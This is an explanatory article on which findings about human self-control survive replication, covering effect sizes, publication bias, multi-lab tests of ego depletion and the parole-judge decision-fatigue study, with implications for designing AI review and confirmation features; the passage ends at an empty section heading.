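# Which findings about human self-control survive replication, and what AI design should assume

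## What does it take for a psychological finding to survive replication?

Replication means running a study again with new data to see whether its result recurs. It matters for AI design because many products and rules are based on psychological findings about when people fail. A chatbot suggests a break after a long session because its designers assume that people tire or lose the will to stop. A coding agent asks its user to confirm before it deletes files because its designers assume that a prompt makes people think. A bank requires an employee to approve each loan decision that an AI system recommends because it assumes the employee will notice the bad ones. If the assumption behind a feature is wrong, the feature may do nothing, and in the bank's case it may do harm, because everyone else will believe that somebody is checking.

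These cases involve separate capacities, which psychologists measure in different ways. Self-control is the ability to hold back an impulse for the sake of a longer-term aim. Sustained attention is the ability to keep noticing signals over a long period, and researchers measure it by counting missed targets and false alarms. Reliance on advice is the degree to which a person adopts another's answer, and it is best measured by what the person does when that answer is wrong. A disciplined, alert employee can still approve a bad loan because the system that recommended it was right the last two hundred times. So resolving the dispute over ego depletion, the claim that using self-control on one task impairs self-control on the next, would not settle whether a reviewer will catch a machine's mistake.

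### Measuring the size of an effect

Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Suppose reviewers who see a warning catch 21.5 errors on average, reviewers who see no warning catch 20, and the standard deviation is 5. Then d is 1.5 divided by 5, or 0.3. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

A more intuitive version is the chance that a random person from the treated group scores above a random person from the control group. McGraw and Wong proposed this statistic in 1992. Wuensch explains in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic* (2015) how to get it from d: divide d by √2 and look up the share of a normal curve that lies below the result. Dividing by √2 accounts for the gap between two randomly chosen people varying more than one person's score does. The method assumes bell-shaped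 scores with a similar spread in both groups.

| Cohen's d | d ÷ √2 | Chance that the treated person scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 51.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.212 | 58.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.424 | 66.4% |

Wuensch gives the height difference between young American men and women as d = 2.0, which means that a random man is taller than a random woman 92% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Almost no effect in the psychology of self-control is close to that large.

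Small effects also take larger samples to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting d = 0.6, a simple two-group experiment needs roughly 45 people in each group. For d = 0.3 it needs about 175, and for d = 0.05 about 6,300. A technology company can run an experiment that large in an afternoon, but a psychology department generally cannot.

### Why published effects run too large

Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones. De Vries and colleagues found that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative trials (reported in *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*).

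The bias hides failed studies and also exaggerates the effects reported in successful ones. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than one time in 20. With 20 people in each group, the observed d has to reach about 0.64 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant result in the right direction from a study of that size overstates the effect at least threefold, even if the researchers did nothing wrong.

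Flexible analysis adds to the problem because researchers still have to decide, after collecting data, whom to exclude, what to do with outliers and how to combine several questions into one score. *Meta-analyzing the multiverse* (Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues, 2023) took the data from ten preregistered projects, with 211 samples in total, and computed the results that each laboratory could have reported under other defensible decisions. In one of the projects, which tested ego depletion in 24 laboratories, the choices typically allowed about 20,000 analyses per laboratory, and one laboratory's estimate varied by as much as d = 0.97.

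They then simulated researchers who report only the most significant result they can find. In the worst-affected project, the pooled average rose from d = −0.03 to d = 0.45, turning a null effect into a medium one. Statistical corrections for publication bias did not fix this inflation, and larger samples did little to prevent it. Still, in 205 of 294 cases, no combination of choices produced a significant result in the predicted direction, so fishing for results works less often than the number of possible analyses would suggest.

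Preregistration removes most of this freedom by having researchers publicly fix their hypothesis, sample and analysis before collecting data. A stricter form, the registered report, also deals with publication bias. In the procedure that *Practical routes to preregistration* describes, the journal reviews the plan before anyone collects data and commits to publishing the study whatever the results.

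*Preregistration in practice* cites two studies that found large differences between preregistered and other research. Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 44% of registered reports in psychology and in 96% of ordinary papers. Schäfer and Schwarz found a median effect size of 0.16 in preregistered publications and 0.36 in the others. Some of this gap may arise because researchers choose preregistration for claims they already doubt, so it is not a clean measure of bias. Still, it is implausible on its face that 96% of the hypotheses tested in ordinary papers are right.

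### One experiment in many laboratories

In a multi-lab replication, many laboratories run the same experiment under a shared, preregistered protocol and pool the results. Many Labs 2, which *Kinds of Replication* discusses, tested 28 findings with 15,305 participants in 125 samples across 36 countries. Fifteen replicated. Whether an effect appeared generally depended little on the laboratory or sample.

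These projects give much smaller estimates than meta-analysis, an older method that averages results from published studies. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson compared the two methods for 15 psychological effects in *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects*. The meta-analytic estimates were about three times as large.

Publication bias may not fully explain why meta-analyses report larger effects than multi-lab replications. In *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) reanalysed 13 of the 15 meta-analyses, excluding every significant result in the expected direction to simulate the worst possible publication bias. The average estimate fell from d = 0.39 to d = 0.17, but in eight of the 13 cases the meta-analytic estimate was still larger than the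 multi-lab one.

Lewis and colleagues suspect that standardised materials are partly responsible. One original study asked non-Muslim British students to imagine meeting a British Muslim. In the multi-lab version, 34 of 35 sites in nine countries used Muslims as the outgroup, although prejudice against Muslims probably differs considerably between those countries. When two of the team first tried to repeat a category-learning study, they got d = 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original. After they removed a handful of apparently trivial differences in method, they got 0.71. A null result from many laboratories is therefore strong evidence against the effect under the protocol they used, but somewhat weaker evidence against the underlying idea.

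### Heterogeneity, and what an average leaves out

Heterogeneity is real variation in an effect's size between studies, beyond chance. Defenders of a finding that failed to replicate often appeal to it, arguing that the effect may exist only among certain people or in certain places. *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size* (Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen, 2020) checked 68 effects from 13 multi-lab projects and found no significant heterogeneity in 48 of them. The tests had on average only a 43% chance of detecting small variation, so they could not rule it out. But variation grew with the size of the average effect, and effects that averaged close to zero tended not to vary. Heterogeneity is therefore a poor defence of a finding whose effect averages close to zero across replications.

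However, those laboratories all followed the same protocol, while each product team changes the wording, timing, users and stakes. A designer should therefore expect more variation than a multi-lab project finds. Even laboratories that share a protocol may disagree if their populations truly differ. *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) points out that the laboratories are then testing slightly different hypotheses, and that larger samples make each one's conclusion depend more on its own population.

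For this reason a designer needs the prediction interval as well as the average. A 95% confidence interval gives the plausible range for the *average* effect. A 95% prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect should fall in 95% of comparable new studies. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, compute it as

μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

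where μ is the average effect, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier close to 2 when there are many studies. Take an invented meta-analysis of 30 studies of some warning message, with μ = 0.3, τ = 0.25 and SE = 0.05. The confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 0.40, which looks like a safe bet. The prediction interval runs from −0.22 to 0.82. In about one new setting in eight, the warning would make things worse. More studies would shrink SE and tighten the confidence interval, but they would not shrink τ, because τ describes the world and not the researchers' ignorance of it.

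In a real medical example from Siemens and colleagues, exercise-based rehabilitation improved quality of life in heart-failure patients by an average of 7.39 points, with a confidence interval from 4.47 to 10.30. The threshold for a benefit that patients would notice was 5 points. The prediction interval ran from a gain of nearly 20 points to a loss of about 5. The team expects a worthwhile benefit in 65% of comparable studies, a negligible effect in 32%, and harm in just under 3%. A hospital might well accept those odds, but it could not calculate them from the average alone.

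Findings about wording hold up less well. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) covers 1,149 studies of 30 choices in writing persuasive messages, such as whether to stress gains or losses, or whether to tell a story. The typical average advantage of the better option was a correlation of about 0.10, and the prediction intervals included both positive and negative values, so the option that was better on average could do worse in a new study. Specifying the conditions under which an option was supposed to work did not solve this. Both messages in a comparison may still have persuaded people, since the studies measured only the difference between them. But a team cannot pick the better wording from the literature and will have to test it on its own users.

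### How often findings replicate

When a designer knows only that a journal published a finding, the best available base rate for whether it will replicate comes from SCORE. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded this programme to study the credibility of social and behavioural research. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The teams used original materials where they could, had their plans peer-reviewed in advance, and had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

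About half the claims replicated. With each paper counted once, 49.3% of replications gave a significant result in the original direction, 40.4% gave a null result, and 9.7% gave a significant result in the opposite direction. With each claim counted separately, 55.1% replicated. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. For two groups of equal size, that is roughly a drop from d = 0.5 to d = 0.2, or from a 64% to a 56% chance that a treated person scores higher than an untreated one. Psychology did about as well as the other fields. Of its 58 papers, 49.0% replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.11.

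Other projects have reported results above and below this figure. An earlier psychology project, summarised in *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects*, repeated 100 studies and found significant results in the original direction for 36%. A smaller project in experimental economics did so for 61% of 18 studies. *Eleven years of student replication projects* reports an average success score of 49% across 176 replications.

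How many findings "replicate" also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures, and the rate ran from 28.6% to 74.8%. Five of them give an idea of the spread:

| What counts as success | Papers that pass |
|---|---|
| Original and replication data, pooled, give a significant effect in the original direction | 74.8% |
| The replication effect is not clearly too small for the original study to have had a one-in-three chance of detecting it | 69% |
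| The replication is significant in the original direction | 49.3% |
| The replication alone gives strong evidence for an effect, with a Bayes factor above 10 | 35% |
| The original estimate lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 28.6% |

If an original study finds d = 0.5 and a large replication finds d = 0.3, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 0.4, the replication succeeds on significance and on pooling because the effect is clearly above zero. It fails on the interval measure because 0.5 lies outside the interval. Pooling is the most lenient measure because every original result was positive, and any bias behind those results carries over into the combined estimate. The interval measure is the strictest because it requires an effect of the same size, so a replication fails if its effect is much larger or much smaller than the original. Not every measure suited every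 paper, which also explains some of the spread.

The base rate needs careful handling because SCORE selected only positive results, so some shrinkage was bound to happen, and the teams could replicate only what was feasible. A single failure can also be a false negative. Journals have tightened their rules since 2018, so newer papers may do better. The direction of a published finding is much more dependable than its size. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) summarises a companion study in which independent analysts reanalysed the original data from 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original d.

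### Three tests for a claim about human weakness

Before relying on a finding about self-control, a designer can check whether the effect recurs when independent researchers preregister the study and collect new data. The designer can also check how large the effect is in those studies, rather than in the ones that made it famous, and whether it holds in the setting where people will use the design.

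A finding can replicate and still be of little use. An effect of d = 0.05 may be worth having if producing it takes only one line of text on a screen that millions of people see, but it is worthless as the only barrier against a rare and catastrophic error. An effect that small is often enough for a nudge, which changes how a choice is presented without forbidding anything, but it is usually too small for human review.

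Setting is the hardest of the three to check from a journal article. For the bank employee, it includes how often the AI system is wrong, how many cases arrive in an hour, and whether a manager will back someone who says no. An experiment in which half of the system's answers are wrong is weak evidence about an office where one in a thousand is wrong.

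## Does willpower run out after brief use?

In 1998 Baumeister, Bratslavsky, Muraven and Tice ran the experiment that made ego depletion famous. They seated hungry students in a room that smelled of baking, in front of a bowl of radishes and a plate of cookies and chocolates. Some students ate the sweets. Others had to eat radishes and leave the sweets alone, which took self-control. A comparison group saw no food. All the students then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice. This was impossible, and the researchers timed how long each student kept trying. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes on average, compared with about 19 minutes for students who had eaten sweets and about 21 for those who had seen no food.

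Researchers later used this two-task design in hundreds of studies. One group starts with a task that demands self-control, while the other does an easier version. Both groups then do the same second task, which also demands self-control but looks unrelated. If the first group does worse on it, the researchers infer that the earlier effort hurt their performance. In other early experiments, people who had exaggerated or stifled their emotions during a film gave up sooner when squeezing a handgrip, and people who had suppressed a forbidden thought were worse at holding back laughter.

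Roy Baumeister, the social psychologist behind this work, explained the results with what he called the strength model. It holds that every act of self-control draws on one limited store of energy, much as every lift draws on the same muscle. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister traces the idea to patterns he noticed in older research, such as that people who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both. Because all self-control draws on the same store, the model predicts that refusing a cookie should make it harder to work on geometry problems, control one's temper or limit one's drinking. It also predicts that a few minutes of self-control should be enough to produce a visible effect, since the store is small. For a while the literature seemed to support these predictions. Friese, Loschelder and colleagues (2019), in *Is ego depletion real?*, list studies in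 which people who had already exerted self-control then persisted less, ate more unhealthy food, drank more alcohol or smoked.

Researchers found early on that depleted people performed well again when offered a good enough incentive, although they were even more depleted afterwards. People who had run out of energy could not have done this. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) therefore proposed that the brain monitors its energy use and cuts back when the current rate looks unsustainable, well before the energy runs out.

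### Sugar as the fuel

If self-control uses up a source of energy, blood sugar is the obvious candidate. In 2007 Gailliot and colleagues reported that blood glucose fell after self-control tasks, and that a sugared drink restored performance while an artificially sweetened one did not. Hagger, Wood and colleagues pooled 83 studies in *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010) and also found a significant effect on blood glucose.

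Molden and colleagues reported in 2012 that people recovered self-control after only rinsing their mouths with a sugar solution, which is evidence against the glucose explanation. Sugar that isn't swallowed can't refuel the brain, so the taste may instead signal a reward. None of the multi-laboratory projects described below tested glucose, so the claim that it restores willpower depends on older studies and any bias in them. A wellness app that recommends a snack to restore willpower therefore has little evidence to support it.

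### A large published average

Hagger and colleagues combined 198 tests of the two-task design and found an average effect of d = 0.62, with a confidence interval from 0.57 to 0.67. With an effect of that size, about 67% of the time a person who had not exerted self-control would outperform one who had.

Carter and McCullough reanalysed the same 198 tests in 2014, checking whether smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. After correcting for this bias, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Carter and colleagues published a stricter meta-analysis the next year, which *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* summarises. They added unpublished studies, excluded studies that used questionable tasks, and found a reliable effect on only one type of outcome, standardised test scores.

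Two members of the 2010 team, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), acknowledged in a commentary that the corrected figure was close to zero. But corrections for publication bias depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, and researchers disagree about those assumptions. They needed new data, which journals would publish whatever the result, to settle the question.

### Three multi-laboratory tests and a reanalysis

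Hagger and Chatzisarantis organised the earliest of these tests, reported in *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger et al., 2016). In it, 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people with two computer tasks. Participants first saw words on a screen and pressed a button whenever a word contained the letter "e", but the depletion group had to hold back if the "e" was near another vowel. Everyone then saw sets of three digits, such as 112, and pressed the key for the digit that differed from the other two, which is harder when the digit's position conflicts with its value. The pooled effect was d = 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Two laboratories found a significant depletion effect, and another found a significant effect in the opposite direction. According to Discover Magazine, 22 of the teams had predicted at least a small depletion effect.

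The team took its procedure from a 2014 experiment by Sripada, Kessler and Jonides. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource*, Sripada and his colleagues accepted that their result had not recurred but warned against dismissing ego depletion altogether. Baumeister and Vohs objected that the 2016 protocol skipped the usual first stage, in which everyone spends several minutes crossing out every "e" so that holding back later means breaking a habit. Vadillo, Gold and Osman (2018), in *Searching for the bottom of the ego well*, point out that Sripada's original experiment also skipped this stage and still produced a positive result.

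Vadillo and colleagues also tested ego depletion using data that other researchers had collected for a different purpose. In that project, Many Labs 3, students did a series of short tasks in random order. One was the Stroop task, in which a person names the colour of the letters while ignoring the word they spell, such as "red" printed in blue. Another was a set of anagrams, some of them unsolvable, which students could abandon at any time. If the Stroop task depletes people, students who did it before the anagrams should have given up sooner, but among 2,062 students, they did not. The analysis had a 98% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.18. However, students persisted nearly as long late in the session as early on, so the anagrams may be a poor measure of any kind of fatigue.

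An earlier preregistered experiment by Junhua Dang had found an effect of about 0.48. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Dang, Barker and colleagues, 2021) repeated it in 12 laboratories with 1,775 people. The depletion group did 256 Stroop trials, three quarters of which had mismatched words and colours, while the control group saw only matching ones. Both groups then did the antisaccade task, in which a flash appears on one side of the screen and a letter appears very briefly on the other. People have to resist looking at the flash to identify the letter.

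The depletion group made slightly more errors, with d = 0.10 and a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.19. It also responded more slowly, with the same effect size. When the team excluded people who might have been guessing, the effect on speed rose to 0.16, but the effect on errors stayed at 0.10. So the multi-laboratory estimate was statistically significant but about a fifth the size of the original one. A researcher would need 1,571 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

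The largest test of ego depletion also had the most input from researchers who believed in the effect. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) reports data from 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Kathleen Vohs, a long-standing collaborator of Baumeister, led the project with Brandon Schmeichel. Experts in ego depletion proposed the tasks, and the participating laboratories chose the ones they considered most effective and practical. Independent analysts ran the main tests before Vohs and Schmeichel saw any data.

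Twenty of the laboratories used a paper version of the letter task, including the habit-forming stage that the 2016 protocol lacked. To form the habit, everyone crossed out each "e" for 7 minutes. For the next 8 minutes, the control group carried on, while the depletion group followed complicated rules about neighbouring vowels. Everyone then tried to trace figures, two of which were impossible to trace, much as in the radish experiment. In the other 16 laboratories, people wrote about a recent trip for 5 minutes, and the depletion group could not use any word containing "a" or "n". They then estimated unfamiliar quantities, such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

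The overall effect was d = 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The data were about four times more likely if the true effect was zero than if it was around 0.3. One of the 36 laboratories found a significant effect, and 13 had estimates in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The team excluded 30% of participants under its preregistered rules, more than expected. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. The result most favourable to depletion was for time spent on the figures, where the depletion group gave up 27 seconds sooner, after an average of about 16 and a half minutes. In 1998 the gap between the radish eaters and the sweet eaters was more than 10 minutes.

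The average effect size, weighted by precision, is about 0.07 across the three projects that gave effect sizes for short tasks (0.04, 0.10 and 0.06), with a confidence interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.12. There may be a real effect, but it is about a ninth of the published average from 2010.

### Half an hour of hard work

Dang and colleagues suspected in 2021 that the tasks had been too short. They noted that most studies had tired participants for less than 10 minutes, which might exhaust some and only warm up others. They pointed to two studies that found medium to large effects after an hour or more of effort, including *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions* (Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski, 2019).

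*Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with a much longer first task. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding antisaccade task, then did a go/no-go task, which requires pressing a key for most signals and holding back for a few. Across 14 laboratory and online samples totaling 2,078 people, the effect was between 0.31 and 0.35. The estimates varied little more between samples than chance would produce, and the data were over 700 times more likely if the effect was real than if it was zero.

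| Project | What the depletion group did first | People | Cohen's d | Chance that someone from the control group does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 23 laboratories | Short letter task on a computer | 2,141 | 0.04 | 51% |
| 2021, 12 laboratories | 256 Stroop trials | 1,775 | 0.10 | 53% |
| 2021, 36 laboratories | 8 minutes of complicated letter rules, or 5 minutes of restricted writing | 3,531 | 0.06 | 52% |
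| 2025, 14 samples | 30 to 40 minutes of a hard antisaccade task | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 | 59% to 60% |

Duration is the most likely reason for the difference, partly because Dang's team had published that prediction beforehand. But the projects also used different tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of duration. The two tasks used in 2025 are also unusually similar, since both require people to suppress an automatic response, so finding an effect with them is weaker evidence that resisting a cookie makes people worse at geometry.

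### Did the 2025 study vindicate ego depletion?

Baumeister thinks ego depletion may be the best-replicated finding in all of social psychology, and he invites anyone who disagrees to name a better-replicated one. He cites hundreds of published successes, almost no results in the opposite direction, several preregistered successes, and field studies of tired professionals such as doctors and accountants. He also counts two multi-laboratory projects as complete successes and two as partial ones. He argues that most of the failures came from researchers who never managed to deplete their participants, so they did not really test the theory.

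The hundreds of published successes are weak evidence because publication bias would produce the same pattern. Baumeister replies that if the successes were luck, there should be just as many lucky results showing that people do *better* after exerting self-control. But this assumes that researchers publish every result they get. A result that contradicts the theory is easy to dismiss as a botched experiment, and researchers who try several analyses usually stop at one that gives the result they expected. In the 2016 project, which the journal had agreed in advance to publish, two results were significant in the predicted direction and one in the opposite direction.

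Vohs and colleagues collected the data needed to check his argument about failed depletion. They asked participants how difficult and effortful the first task had been, and the depletion group's ratings were higher by d = 1.64, a very large difference, so these people had clearly exerted themselves. Participants who had to write without the letters "a" and "n" found their task especially hard (d = 3.09 compared with their control group), yet their performance on the next task was essentially unaffected (d = 0.01).

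A defender could answer that effort is not the same as depletion. The depletion group felt only slightly more tired than the control group (d = 0.24), and in an exploratory analysis the effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue. Dang reanalysed the 2016 data and similarly found a significant effect among people who said they had tried harder. Neither analysis is a fair test, because people were not randomly assigned to feel tired or try hard. Someone who feels exhausted after 8 minutes of crossing out letters may have slept badly, and would have done worse on the second task anyway.

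*Challenges to Ego-Depletion Research Go beyond the Replication Crisis* (Lurquin and Miyake, 2017) argued that more replications would not settle the debate until researchers had clarified the theory's concepts. If researchers cannot say in advance which tasks deplete people, they can blame any failed replication on the task. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) concluded that even the 36-laboratory project had not settled whether ego depletion exists.

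Baumeister also blames computers for failed replications. He says that most multi-laboratory replications in social psychology fail, and that the few successes mostly involve live interaction with an experimenter. The ego depletion replications show the opposite pattern. The 36-laboratory project used live experimenters and pen and paper and found an effect of 0.06, while the 2025 project, which Baumeister celebrates, used computer tasks and tested some people online.

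He also complains that an editor made the 36-laboratory team bury its positive result in a supplement. The details are in the supplement, but the abstract reports the full-sample effect of 0.08 and says it was significant. Even if this counts as a success, the effect is so small that almost nobody would notice it.

Some preregistered experiments did find an effect. Besides the three by Dang's teams, Garrison, Finley and Schmeichel ran two with over 1,000 people in 2019 and found an effect of about 0.20 after a writing task. This is the best single piece of evidence that brief effort can matter, but it came from one team, and 0.20 is above the range that the three large projects together suggest. Ego depletion, at least in the form that made it famous, is not the best-replicated finding in social psychology. More than half of the 28 findings in Many Labs 2 replicated under their own protocols,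 without quadrupling the length of a task.

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who once worked on ego depletion and later became one of its best-known critics, accepts the 2025 result but thinks it has the wrong name. He points out in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* that the original theory treated depletion as something special that a few minutes of resisting temptation could cause. Psychologists have known for over a century about mental fatigue, the tiredness and reduced willingness to exert effort that follow long demanding work. Inzlicht argues that if the effect takes 30 to 40 minutes to produce, researchers are studying mental fatigue.

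He also argues that the new study cannot validate the old ones. There are apparently more than 1,000 studies of ego depletion, and most used short tasks. Researchers would have to test their claims about impulse buying, prejudice and decision-making from scratch, with longer tasks and about 320 people per experiment.

The data support Inzlicht on this point. Evidence that a 40-minute task works does not make a study that used a 5-minute task more credible. But he overstates the case against brief effort when he says that two huge replications found "nothing", since he leaves out Dang's significant effect of 0.10. He also says that fatigue typically takes hours to appear, whereas Dang's participants needed about half an hour. Inzlicht and Baumeister disagree less than their titles suggest. Baumeister now calls ego depletion "a kind of fatigue" and blames the 2016 failure partly on a procedure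 that was too quick to tire anyone.

### Unable or unwilling?

In 2012 Inzlicht and Schmeichel proposed that people who have exerted self-control become less willing to continue, though they are still able to. On their account, effort is unpleasant, and as the unpleasantness builds up, people care less about doing what they should and more about doing something enjoyable. An employee who stops checking figures at the end of a long session could still check them, but no longer wants to.

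Vohs and colleagues tested the motivational account by asking people how motivated they had felt during the second task. The depletion and control groups gave nearly identical answers (d = 0.04). This is only weak evidence against that account, because performance barely changed either, which left little decline for a loss of motivation to explain. People may also be poor judges of their own motivation. Dang and colleagues said their 2021 data could not distinguish the two accounts.

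The incentive findings fit the motivational account easily, since a reward gives people a reason to make the effort. They also fit Baumeister's revised theory, in which people conserve energy but can still use it when something matters. Under both accounts, tired people should perform well when the stakes are high enough, so designers can use that prediction without waiting for psychologists to agree on the cause. The evidence for it comes from older studies, though, and no multi-laboratory project has tested it.

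### Does it depend on what people believe about willpower?

Job, Dweck and Walton reported in 2010 that willpower runs out only for people who think it does. They asked 60 people whether strenuous mental activity uses up energy that they then have to restore, and gave them the letter task followed by a Stroop task. Only people who believed that willpower was limited did worse on the Stroop task after the harder letter task. Job's group later reported that sugary drinks helped depleted people only if they held this belief. In 2017 Savani and Job reported that in India, where many people believe that mental effort is energising, exerting self-control *improved* performance on the next task.

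If these results held up, an app could make its users more resilient simply by telling them that their willpower was unlimited. *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?* (Carruth, Ramos and Miyake, 2023) gives several reasons to doubt them. The original analysis seems to have treated 1,440 Stroop trials from 60 people as if they came from 1,440 different people, which makes chance patterns look like much stronger evidence than they are.

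Carruth and colleagues repeated the experiment with 187 people and a preregistered plan. They found no overall depletion effect. Beliefs significantly affected one measure, the error rate, but in the opposite direction from what Job's team had reported. That result disappeared when they removed one person who erred on 61.5% of the difficult trials. Their sample was too small to reliably detect an effect below about d = 0.41, so this failure to replicate would not be decisive on its own.

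Other studies also offer little support. The same researchers reviewed 13 studies, and eight found no influence of beliefs. Of the five that found some influence, only one clearly supported the original claim, and two found the opposite pattern. Seven of the eight studies that found no influence were preregistered and had shared data, compared with one of the other five. In the 36-laboratory project, about 2,450 people answered the willpower questions, and their answers did not predict who would show depletion. In Dang's 2021 project, beliefs seemed to matter for reaction times but not for errors, and the link with reaction times disappeared when the team excluded likely guessers.

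Job suggested that the replication failed because Carruth's team used sharp text, whereas the original depletion group read blurry text. People given a sloppy-looking page might feel freer to slack off, so their beliefs about willpower would have more influence. This is possible, but the original article did not mention it, and an effect that depends on blurry print would have little practical use. A better defence is that nearly all of these studies used short tasks, which caused hardly any depletion for beliefs to influence. Beliefs might matter more after 40 minutes of hard work, but that guess is not a sound basis for product design.

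### What a designer may assume

A few minutes of effort should not noticeably weaken a person's self-control, so a coding agent can ask for permission to delete files even if the user has just spent 5 minutes writing a difficult prompt. The short-task projects cannot rule out a tiny effect, but together they make an effect larger than about 0.12 unlikely. If people approve such requests carelessly, the designer should look for another explanation, such as habit or a belief that nothing important is at stake.

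After half an hour or more of continuous, demanding work, a designer should expect a modest decline in performance. Suppose fresh reviewers catch 20 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the 2025 result carried over to their work, tired reviewers would average about 18.4. That difference matters when thousands of people do the reviewing, and it is a reasonable argument for scheduling the most important checks early. But it is small enough that many tired reviewers would still do better than many fresh ones.

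The figure of 18.4 is also less certain than it looks, because the participants in 2025 were suppressing automatic responses, not judging loans or reading code. The result does not show how long a break would have to be to restore performance, and it provides little evidence about how long someone can safely use a chatbot. A timer in an app counts 40 minutes of hard review the same as 40 minutes of idle conversation, but only the hard review resembles what the researchers tested.

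## Do decisions get worse over a working day?

The longest first task in the multi-laboratory tests of ego depletion lasted 40 minutes, but people may review loan applications or an AI system's recommendations all day. Decision fatigue is the claim that a run of decisions makes later ones worse. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, describe it as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort.

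Anyone who staffs a review queue needs to know whether decisions get worse over a working day, and whether that depends on the number of decisions or the hours worked. A manager should cap each reviewer's cases if the number matters, but shorter shifts or more breaks would make more sense if the hours do.

### The parole judges

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. Each judge ruled on about 23 cases a day, spending roughly six minutes on each. Breaks for a morning snack and lunch split the day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after the break.

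The team suggested that mentally tired judges fall back on the easiest option, which is to leave the prisoner where he is. Rejections did seem easier. They took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for approvals, and their written verdicts were about half as long.

The fall to almost zero partly depends on which cases go into the graph. Sessions varied in length, so only a few produced the latest cases. The published graph covers 95% of the cases in each session. Danziger and colleagues mention in their supplement that the drop is about 45 percentage points instead of 65 when the graph covers 80%.

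Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, converted the fall in favorable rulings from 65% to 5% into an effect size of d = 1.96. That is about the size of the height difference between young men and women, and about three times the average published effect for ego depletion before correction for bias. Lakens (2017), in *Impossibly hungry judges*, argues that an effect this large is unlikely to be psychological.

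### Case order and scheduling

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected in 2011 that the cases did not come up in random order. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session. These prisoners are less likely to get parole anyway, so approvals would fall towards the end of a session even if the judge did not tire. The original team replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation, but Glöckner points out that they did not report whether the decline became smaller.

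His own objection applies even if the cases come up in random order. He simulated a judge who never gets tired or makes a mistake. This judge faces 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserve approval, and approvals take longer than rejections by the same margin as in the real hearings. Each session lasts up to an hour. If the next case would run past the hour, the judge takes a break and hears that case first afterwards.

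When 15 minutes remain, almost any case fits. When 5 minutes remain, only 12% of the approvals would fit, compared with 46% of the rejections. The share of approvals among the cases that still fit is therefore

(0.36 × 0.12) ÷ (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

instead of the usual 36%. The longer cases, which are more often approvals, move to the start of the next session and raise the approval rate there. The simulated approval rate started at about 45% and fell towards zero, although the judge treated every prisoner correctly.

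This explanation works only if judges can guess roughly how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared, but Glöckner thinks the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer might be enough of a clue. When he simulated a judge who could not guess, the drop shrank to about 15 points. This smaller drop came from leaving out the last 5% of cases, combined with a slight tendency for consecutive rulings to agree. He concludes that scheduling could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points. Scheduling does not easily explain why judges were also so lenient first thing in the morning.

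### New rulings from the same courts

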